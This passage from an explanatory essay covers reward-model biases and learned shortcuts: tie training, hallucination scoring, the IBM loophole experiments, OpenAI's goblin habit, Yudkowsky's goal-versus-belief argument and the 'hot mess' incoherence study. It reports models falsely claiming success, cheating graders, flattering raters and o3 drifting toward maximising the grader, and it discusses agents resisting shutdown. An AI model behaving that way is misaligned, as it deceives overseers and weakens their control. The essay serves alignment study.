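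The method from *One Bias After Another* did better, although its own developers ran the comparison. It reduced the average within-prompt correlation on general requests from 0.10 to 0.04.

Lamparth and colleagues also penalised length directly while training a chatbot with 3 billion weights by reinforcement learning. Average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had changed neither. The researchers conclude that the pressure to score well had moved from length to confidence, which fits the finding that reward models give hedged answers lower scores. Part of the lost accuracy may simply be because shorter answers leave less room for working out a solution. Anyone measuring only length would have called the penalty a success.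 Of the 30 published corrections the team reviewed, none came with enough measurements to rule out this kind of problem.

### Training on ties

Collecting more comparisons may not remove a reward model's bias. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analysed a model that scores answers by a weighted sum of their features. They studied DPO, which uses no separate reward model, but the mathematics is similar. They proved that spurious features generally keep some weight even with unlimited data, at least when differences in score are small. This can happen because the preferred answers contain more of the spurious feature on average, or because the spurious feature is correlated with a core feature and is given some of its weight.

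The theorem holds only "generally", and the exception is important. If people's choices depend only on the core features, and in the way the model assumes, the two effects cancel and a perfect fit ignores the spurious feature, which agrees with the four-case test. The theorem therefore matters most when the spurious feature helps predict choices that the core features leave uncertain. In that case, the preference data itself rewards the shortcut.

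The proposed remedy is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in a spurious feature, such as a long and a short version of the same correct solution. A coin toss decides which answer the data records as the winner. If a model gives the longer answer an 80% chance of winning, its average loss on such pairs is 0.92, compared with 0.69 if it gives 50%. Training on ties therefore penalizes relying on length, but it leaves the weight on core features largely intact because the two answers don't differ in them.

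In a simplified version of the theory, ties shrink the weight on spurious features to at most this fraction of its former size:

*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *v*)

Here *a* is the share of ordinary comparisons in the data, and *v* is the variance of the spurious features within ties divided by their variance within ordinary comparisons. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and *v* is 5, the fraction is 0.75/2, or about 38%. Adding ties works where adding more of the old kind of data fails, because ties change the source and therefore how a perfect fit behaves.

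Moya and colleagues tested this on a language model that had to choose the better of two invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better, but irrelevant details, such as the size of the lobby, correlated with quality in the training data. After ordinary training, the model was 92% accurate on hotels like those in the training data and 64.2% accurate when the researchers reversed the correlations. Training with ties raised accuracy after the reversal to 86.7% and left accuracy on similar hotels at 92%.

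The choice of ties makes a large difference. In a later version of the hotel task, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (*Selective Tie Learning*, 2026) trained a model without ties, then looked for equally good hotels that it scored very differently. Adding 500 of these ties brought accuracy under reversed correlations to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random.

The researchers knew which hotels in these experiments were equally good because they had invented them, but somebody has to judge whether real answers are equally good. According to a discussion under *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a plain-language account of the method, ties can't take a model beyond the judge's standard. Ties from careful judges could correct the habits of hasty ones. But a judge who enjoys flattery will not call a frank review and a flattering one equally good, so ties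 from that judge would leave the preference for flattery in place.

### When guessing pays

Tests can reward an error without a reward model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Errors about rare facts, such as birthdays, can begin as incidental ones. A model learns very little from a birthday that appears only once in its training text, and it can't infer one person's birthday from another's. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get roughly 20% or more of them wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Fitting that text perfectly would avoid these errors, but it would take an impractical amount of data.

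Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but whether it does depends on the scoring. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer also earns 0, a model that is 30% sure of its best guess can expect 0.3 points from guessing, which is better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the model does better to admit ignorance. The table gives the expected score from guessing at other levels of confidence.

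| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing raises the expected score at any confidence above zero. For guessing to raise it only above some confidence *t*, the penalty has to be *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%.

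Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". A benchmark changes a model only if developers train on similar scoring or use the results to decide which version to keep, and the argument depends on the assumption that they do. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards often has the same flaw, because a program that checks final answers gives the same zero reward for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer.

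Some errors that look like ignorance are therefore rewarded behaviour. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about how likely its answer is to be right, so the model may have enough information to abstain and still score higher by guessing. A larger model will know more birthdays and guess less often, but when it is unsure, the same scoring still favours a guess.

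They propose stating the threshold and the penalty in the instructions for existing benchmarks. They think adding separate tests for made-up answers would help less, because a model that abstained would still score lower on all the other benchmarks.

### Exploits found by chance

Reinforcement learning can also reinforce something a model first did by accident. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments from 2026 in which researchers trained language models in four settings with deliberate loopholes. In one, a model answered questions and reported whether its answers were correct, and the system only occasionally checked the reports. Models falsely claimed success by chance, received a reward for it, and learned to claim success whether or not their answers were correct.

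As with flattery, a low starting rate only delays such a change. But the error in this experiment did not change from incidental to rewarded, because unchecked false claims would have earned reward on the first day of training. Chance affected only when the model discovered them. In another of the four settings, the reward for a summary depended on how many short word sequences it shared with a reference text. There the models earned reward by cheating from the beginning, without needing a lucky discovery.

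A third setting is closer to the cow-on-the-beach example. Models saw harmful and harmless requests in different writing styles, and learned to behave safely in response to one style instead of learning what made a request harmful. IBM Research argues that a training environment can teach a shortcut through a hidden correlation even when the reward is correct.

IBM Research also reports that exploits carried over to new tasks, and that training a second model on a cheating model's output made the second model cheat more. The second model didn't have to find the loophole itself, because its objective was to imitate that output, so cheating counted as correct.

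### After the grader is repaired

Whether a habit fades after developers repair a flawed reward depends a good deal on whether the habit now lowers the score or merely stops raising it. When Beigi and colleagues repaired their flawed programming tests, cheating programs received almost no reward, and the model largely stopped writing them, although it could still explain the exploits.

A harmless mannerism is different, because the model may score the same with or without it under the repaired reward. If so, the mannerism has changed from a rewarded shortcut to an undetermined one, and training on that reward won't push the model to drop it.

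The closest real case is ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin", which rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company traced the habit to an unintended effect of a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other answers to the same problem.

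The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. During training, these mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy instructions, although the reward applied only to answers with them. OpenAI had also reused text from its models as example answers for later training. Many of the examples for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins or gremlins, so occasional mentions counted as correct when the model was trained to imitate those examples.

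In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered mentions of the creatures out of the training data. Yet GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress them. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so this isn't a clean test of whether habits outlast a repair. Still, it shows that correcting the reward may not be enough, because a model can also learn a habit from example answers that contain it.

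### One error, several objectives

A behaviour can still be classified as incidental or rewarded, but only relative to a particular objective. Length bias can be an accident of how the reward model fits human comparisons and, at the same time, a source of reward for the chatbot. Likewise, an invented birthday can start as an accident of text prediction that later scoring rewards.

A prediction about scale has to specify which model grows. A larger reward model, or one trained on better comparisons, may pass fewer accidental preferences on to the chatbot. Enlarging only the chatbot doesn't correct the scores it learns from, and may help it find more ways to raise them.

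Correcting the reward model before training the chatbot removes the incentive before the habit forms. If the developer corrects it only after training, they may also have to penalise the habit or go back to an earlier version of the chatbot, and check whether the chatbot's answers have already become training data for the next chatbot.

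## Will a capable enough system correct its own shortcuts?

Developers can repair a faulty reward or add the examples a dataset lacks. A capable enough system might also find some of its own errors, because errors interfere with whatever it is doing. Many AI safety researchers expect this self-correction to work for mistaken beliefs but not for mistaken goals. If they are right, a system could become extremely capable and still flatter people.

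### Beliefs and goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

Item 20 on the list concerns human raters, who make regular, predictable errors, so the rule that best predicts their ratings must also predict those errors. This agrees with what the perfect-fit test implies about flattery. Yudkowsky also claims that a system that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters, since a powerful system could also get high ratings by deceiving or replacing them. The point about flattery doesn't depend on that claim.

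Item 21 compares beliefs with goals. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which raise its loss, so training corrects the belief. Yudkowsky describes this as "reality hits back". There is also roughly one right answer about what the world is like. But many different goals can fit the same training, and nothing corrects a goal that scores well in training and leads to bad results elsewhere. Such a goal is an undetermined shortcut, like "go right" in CoinRun. Yudkowsky concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", meaning that a system's skills will carry over to new situations where its goals no longer match what its designers wanted. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, yet it produced people whose skills extend to flying to the Moon and whose goals lead them to use contraception.

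Two imagined cases show how the argument would work after training. In the first, the answers to logarithm problems in a model's training data nearly always started with 2, so the model learned to calculate logarithms but also picked up a habit of making the first digit a 2. The base-10 logarithm of 50 is about 1.699, but the model gives 2.699, which is the logarithm of 500. Later calculations that use this answer can be wrong by a factor of ten. If the model is simulating a bridge, the simulation may produce nonsense. A capable model could trace the fault back to the logarithm and recalculate it, even if its trainers never knew about the habit.

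Suppose developers tried to train a model to be kind, but their raters also gave higher scores to answers that pleased them in less healthy ways. The model learned both to be kind and to make people depend on it. It might notice this about itself, but this doesn't make any of its calculations fail. Users keep coming back and the ratings stay high. If the model revises its goals at all, it will judge them by the goals it already has, so it might drop the manipulation, the kindness or neither.

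People seem to behave similarly. Someone who panics in exams may learn to stay calm, because panic lowers their marks. People who use contraception rarely try to change their desires to match what natural selection favors, because the mismatch doesn't keep them from anything they want.

### What self-correction requires

A system will correct its own error only if it has information that reveals the error and the error interferes with something the system is trying to achieve.

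Many systems get little information of this kind. An image classifier gets no feedback when it mislabels a cow, and a chatbot that gives someone a wrong logarithm may get no information about the consequences. Deployed models also usually keep the same weights, so a correction made in one conversation is lost unless someone stores it or trains on it. Thinking for longer is a poor substitute for evidence, as Claude Opus 4's predictions of students' grades showed. A coding agent gets more feedback because it can run its programs and check whether they crash.

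Information alone isn't enough, however. Brennan's imagined drone, which learned to shoot people in hats, can see the result of every shot, but it counts each hit as a success. Self-correction also depends on whether the error defeats the system's own aims, which is a separate question from whether the training objective rewarded it.

| Learned error | Would more of the same training remove it? | Could the system's own failures expose it? |
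|---|---|---|
| Starting logarithms with 2, when the data has exceptions | Yes, eventually | Yes, if the system uses the answers |
| Shooting people in hats, when only soldiers wore hats in the data | No, because both rules fit | No, because each hit counts as a success |
| Writing a bug that programmers often write | No, because imitation rewards it | Yes, if the system runs the program |
| Flattering the people whose ratings train it | No, because the ratings reward it | No, because the flattery works |

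A capable agent might therefore correct some rewarded shortcuts, such as the bugs it learned by imitation. But an incidental error in a goal could last indefinitely once training stops, because only training was correcting it.

The feedback can also be flawed. An agent can learn from a crash that its program has a bug, but if it passes a test by looking up the stored answer, it sees the same result as if it had solved the problem. Agents are most likely to correct their own shortcuts on tasks where success is hard to fake.

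### Could a system learn what its trainers meant?

An optimistic reply is that a capable system will understand what its trainers wanted, even if they made mistakes in the ratings. Learning about the world, including what people value, takes enormous amounts of data, but directing a system towards something it already understands may take very little. Training GPT-3 cost millions of dollars, while adapting it to summarise text cost only thousands. On this view, alignment should get easier as models improve, because they will better understand what the instructions refer to.

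Fine-tuning results are good evidence that a little feedback can change what a model does with its knowledge. They are weaker evidence that the change will be the intended one, because a little feedback can also make a model more sycophantic. A model can also know what people want without acting on it. For example, the programming model that Beigi and colleagues trained could explain why a program was a cheat and still submit programs like it.

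Mistaken goals would be less of a problem if the system also had a stable goal of being corrected. It would then treat its other goals as provisional and check them against its trainers' wishes. But training would have to instil that goal using the same imperfect ratings, and make it strong enough to override the others. Training might instead instil a similar but worse goal, such as doing whatever the grader rewards. The o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues tested moved in that direction during reinforcement learning.

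MIRI's list adds that a goal of accepting correction conflicts with most other goals, because a system can't achieve much once someone has switched it off or changed its aims. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself. He compares the task to teaching 222 + 222 = 555 to a system that understands arithmetic. The exception might hold on the training problems but break on new ones. This argument is strongest for systems that plan consistently over long periods and weaker for a chatbot that answers one question at a time.

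### Does a system pursue its reward?

Some alignment researchers argue that a reward only determines how training changes the weights, and is not a goal that the system either adopts or fails to adopt. If developers penalise a model for lying, training weakens whatever produced those lies. The result could be general honesty, a rule about a few kinds of question, or something stranger. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may give it a treat for lifting its front paws. Likewise, a reward can be useful without perfectly describing what the designers want, as long as it strengthens the right habits.

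These researchers also deny that goals are especially prone to generalising badly. Suppose a developer wants an AI that values bananas and gets one that values fruit in general. If it later fills the world with fruit, its goal hasn't changed or failed to generalise, because it never had the goal the developer wanted. If it had come to value bananas early on, it would have had a reason to steer its later training to preserve that goal. This is hopeful when the early goal is good, but an AI with a bad goal would have the same reason to preserve it.

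They also think Yudkowsky infers too much from evolution. Natural selection didn't train anyone's brain directly. People learn during their lives, partly from built-in rewards such as the pleasure of eating, and the way they acquire values from those rewards is a closer parallel to AI training. Most people care about friends, work and much else besides pleasure, which suggests that learning from reward need not produce something that cares only about reward. This comparison is also loose, because brains and neural networks differ in many ways, but it is probably closer than the one with natural selection.

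The objection is a useful warning about the perfect-fit test, which describes what would score best, not what training will produce. EleutherAI's models, for instance, rarely tried the exploits in their coding problems, so training had little to reinforce. But once a model flatters people and the flattery scores higher, training strengthens the flattery whether or not the model has any goal concerning its ratings. The objection therefore weakens the prediction that a capable system will seize control of its ratings more than the prediction that it will keep flattering people.

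### Noticing a flaw in the feedback

Some people reply to Yudkowsky that training can "hit back" at bad behaviour too. Developers collect examples of safe and harmful behaviour, penalise the harmful kind, and can use AI to produce more and better examples. But the model only gets a score, which includes the raters' mistakes.

Developers can correct the reward once they notice a mistake, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update. But their judgment is also a proxy. If neither they nor their users can tell that an answer is bad, even in hindsight, nobody will correct the reward that produced it.

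Optimists think people's judgments are unreliable mainly in borderline cases. Almost everyone, for example, can reliably say that they don't want to die. AI systems could help people judge harder cases, for instance by arguing opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, a method called debate. Developers can also examine a model's internal activity and test it in simulated situations. These methods could catch many errors, but it is less clear that they would remove flattery, since the final judge may enjoy being flattered.

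Researchers also disagree about how much warning developers will get. If capabilities improve gradually, developers can test each safety method on slightly weaker systems first. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares instead expects a "sharp left turn", when systems start to work really well in areas far beyond their training. Safety methods that had worked until then might fail with little warning.

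### Are the remaining errors systematic?

A commenter under *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the blogger RobertM, draws a testable prediction from this dispute. If capabilities generalise further than alignment, an advanced system's failures should be consistent, because it is competently pursuing the wrong thing; otherwise, more of them should be erratic. Similarly, if scale removes accidents first, we might expect the remaining errors to be increasingly systematic.

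In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein argued for roughly the opposite in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by how coherently they behaved. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings were only impressions, so Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, measured the errors of AI models directly in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026).

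They gave a model each task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much the results differ from one another. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

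Coding tasks give a simple example. Score a program 1 if it passes a particular test and 0 if it fails.

| How often the model passes the test | Bias² | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Half the time | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% of the time | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a model that passes a test with probability *q*, bias² is (1 − *q*)² and variance is *q*(1 − *q*). These add up to 1 − *q*, so error incoherence on that test is *q*, the pass rate. A model that almost always passes is therefore highly "incoherent" when it does fail. Over many tests, the measure is low if most failures come from tests the model always fails.

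### Longer tasks and larger models

Hägele and colleagues' most consistent finding was that error incoherence was higher on science and AI safety questions that a model reasoned about for longer, and on coding tasks in which it took more actions. In Qwen3, a family of open models, the pattern on science questions was nearly the same at every model size.

The arithmetic of the measure doesn't guarantee this result, though several commenters found it unsurprising because longer tasks are harder and models make more mistakes on them. If a harder task only lowered every pass rate by the same amount from the same starting point, error incoherence on the coding tests would fall.

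The team also compared attempts at the same question, which keeps difficulty constant. The longer half of a model's attempts had higher error incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the available answers, while a long chain can make more of them look plausible. If so, the pattern would come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

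Another of the study's results suggests that length itself may not cause the incoherence. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error incoherence fell slightly for all but one. Longer attempts and erratic answers may occur together because both happen when a problem is hard for the model.

The results for size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds on general-knowledge questions. Their error incoherence fell with size on the easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, and those results were noisy. RobertM points out that in Gemma 3, another model family, error incoherence fell with size on four of five question groups and rose slightly only on the hardest.

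Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers concluded that larger networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that the smaller networks missed the target because they couldn't follow the procedure, so the result is little evidence of whether a capable system would pursue the wrong goal. The objection seems right, since every network trained on demonstrations of the same correct target.

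So the expected shift towards systematic errors appeared on some easy questions but was absent or reversed in other tests. This is some evidence against a general rule that scale removes erratic errors first.

### What the measure leaves out

RobertM objects mainly to the word "incoherence", which in ordinary English suggests a system that can't pursue a goal. The measure describes what a system's errors are like, and a system can have erratic errors and still be very effective. For example, a system with a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of a millionth would be almost perfectly "incoherent" on this measure and almost always right. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent.

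Consistency isn't always desirable either. As a commenter on RobertM's post notes, a good poker player has to vary their play to stay unpredictable, and a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be nearly useless.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that an agent may behave incoherently because it loses track of an instruction during a long task, fails to look for information it needs, or has the wrong priorities. The post suggests repeating the relevant instruction just before the agent acts. If the error disappears, the agent had lost track of the instruction and its priorities were fine. The post predicts that losing track of instructions will explain most of the incoherence, but it reports no data.

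One of the researchers replied under RobertM's post that the team agreed with some of the criticism. The researcher wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team had not studied how often models make errors, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. The researcher also agreed that some of the team's writing had overstated what the results imply about superintelligent systems. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

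The disagreement over deception is harder to resolve. A system that deceived people to reach a consistent goal would make systematic errors, so in principle the measure can detect it. But RobertM argues that such a system could look friendly and erratic while researchers were measuring it.

### Systematic errors and rewarded errors

The study's most important limitation on the question of scale is that Hägele and colleagues chose tasks whose objective they believed was sound. The goal was a correct answer and the score measured correctness, so the study couldn't show what happens to rewarded shortcuts.

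Hägele and colleagues split bias into the average gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. Incidental shortcuts contribute to the first gap and rewarded shortcuts to the second. The researchers expect variance and the first gap to shrink towards zero as models become more capable. If the objective is flawed, the second gap would then account for most of the remaining error.

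A calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the gap between behaviour and objective starts at 0.4, and a more capable model has a tenth of that gap and a hundredth of the variance. In the flawed case, the objective is also 0.1 away from what the designers intended, in the same direction as the gap.

| Objective and model | Variance | Bias² | Share of error from variance |
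|---|---|---|---|
| Sound objective, weaker model | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 50% |
| Sound objective, stronger model | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 50% |
| Flawed objective, weaker model | 0.1600 | 0.2500 | 39% |
| Flawed objective, stronger model | 0.0016 | 0.0196 | 8% |

The mix of errors stays the same as the model improves if the objective is sound, but if the objective is flawed, the errors become almost entirely systematic, even though the flaw starts small and never grows. Total error still falls by about 95%, so the flaw could be easy to overlook.

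The table is based on the assumption that greater capability shrinks the gap between behaviour and objective. This isn't guaranteed, since the larger networks trained on the celebrity photographs relied more on the shortcut than the smaller ones.

An incidental shortcut can produce the same wrong answer every time, so a systematic error is not necessarily a rewarded one. Hägele and colleagues sampled the same trained model repeatedly, so undetermined shortcuts can also look systematic in their results. Another training run might have produced a model that followed a different rule and made different errors just as consistently.

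A rewarded habit can also produce erratic results. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for one birthday, but each was the kind of guess that many tests reward. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers reduces variance without affecting bias. Averaging might make the dates more consistent, but it wouldn't teach the model to answer "I don't know."

Researchers could test whether rewarded errors come to dominate by training models of several sizes on an objective with a known flaw, then comparing each model's average behaviour with what the objective rewards and with what its designers intended. If rewarded errors do come to dominate, the larger models should move closer to what the flawed objective rewards without reaching the intended behaviour.
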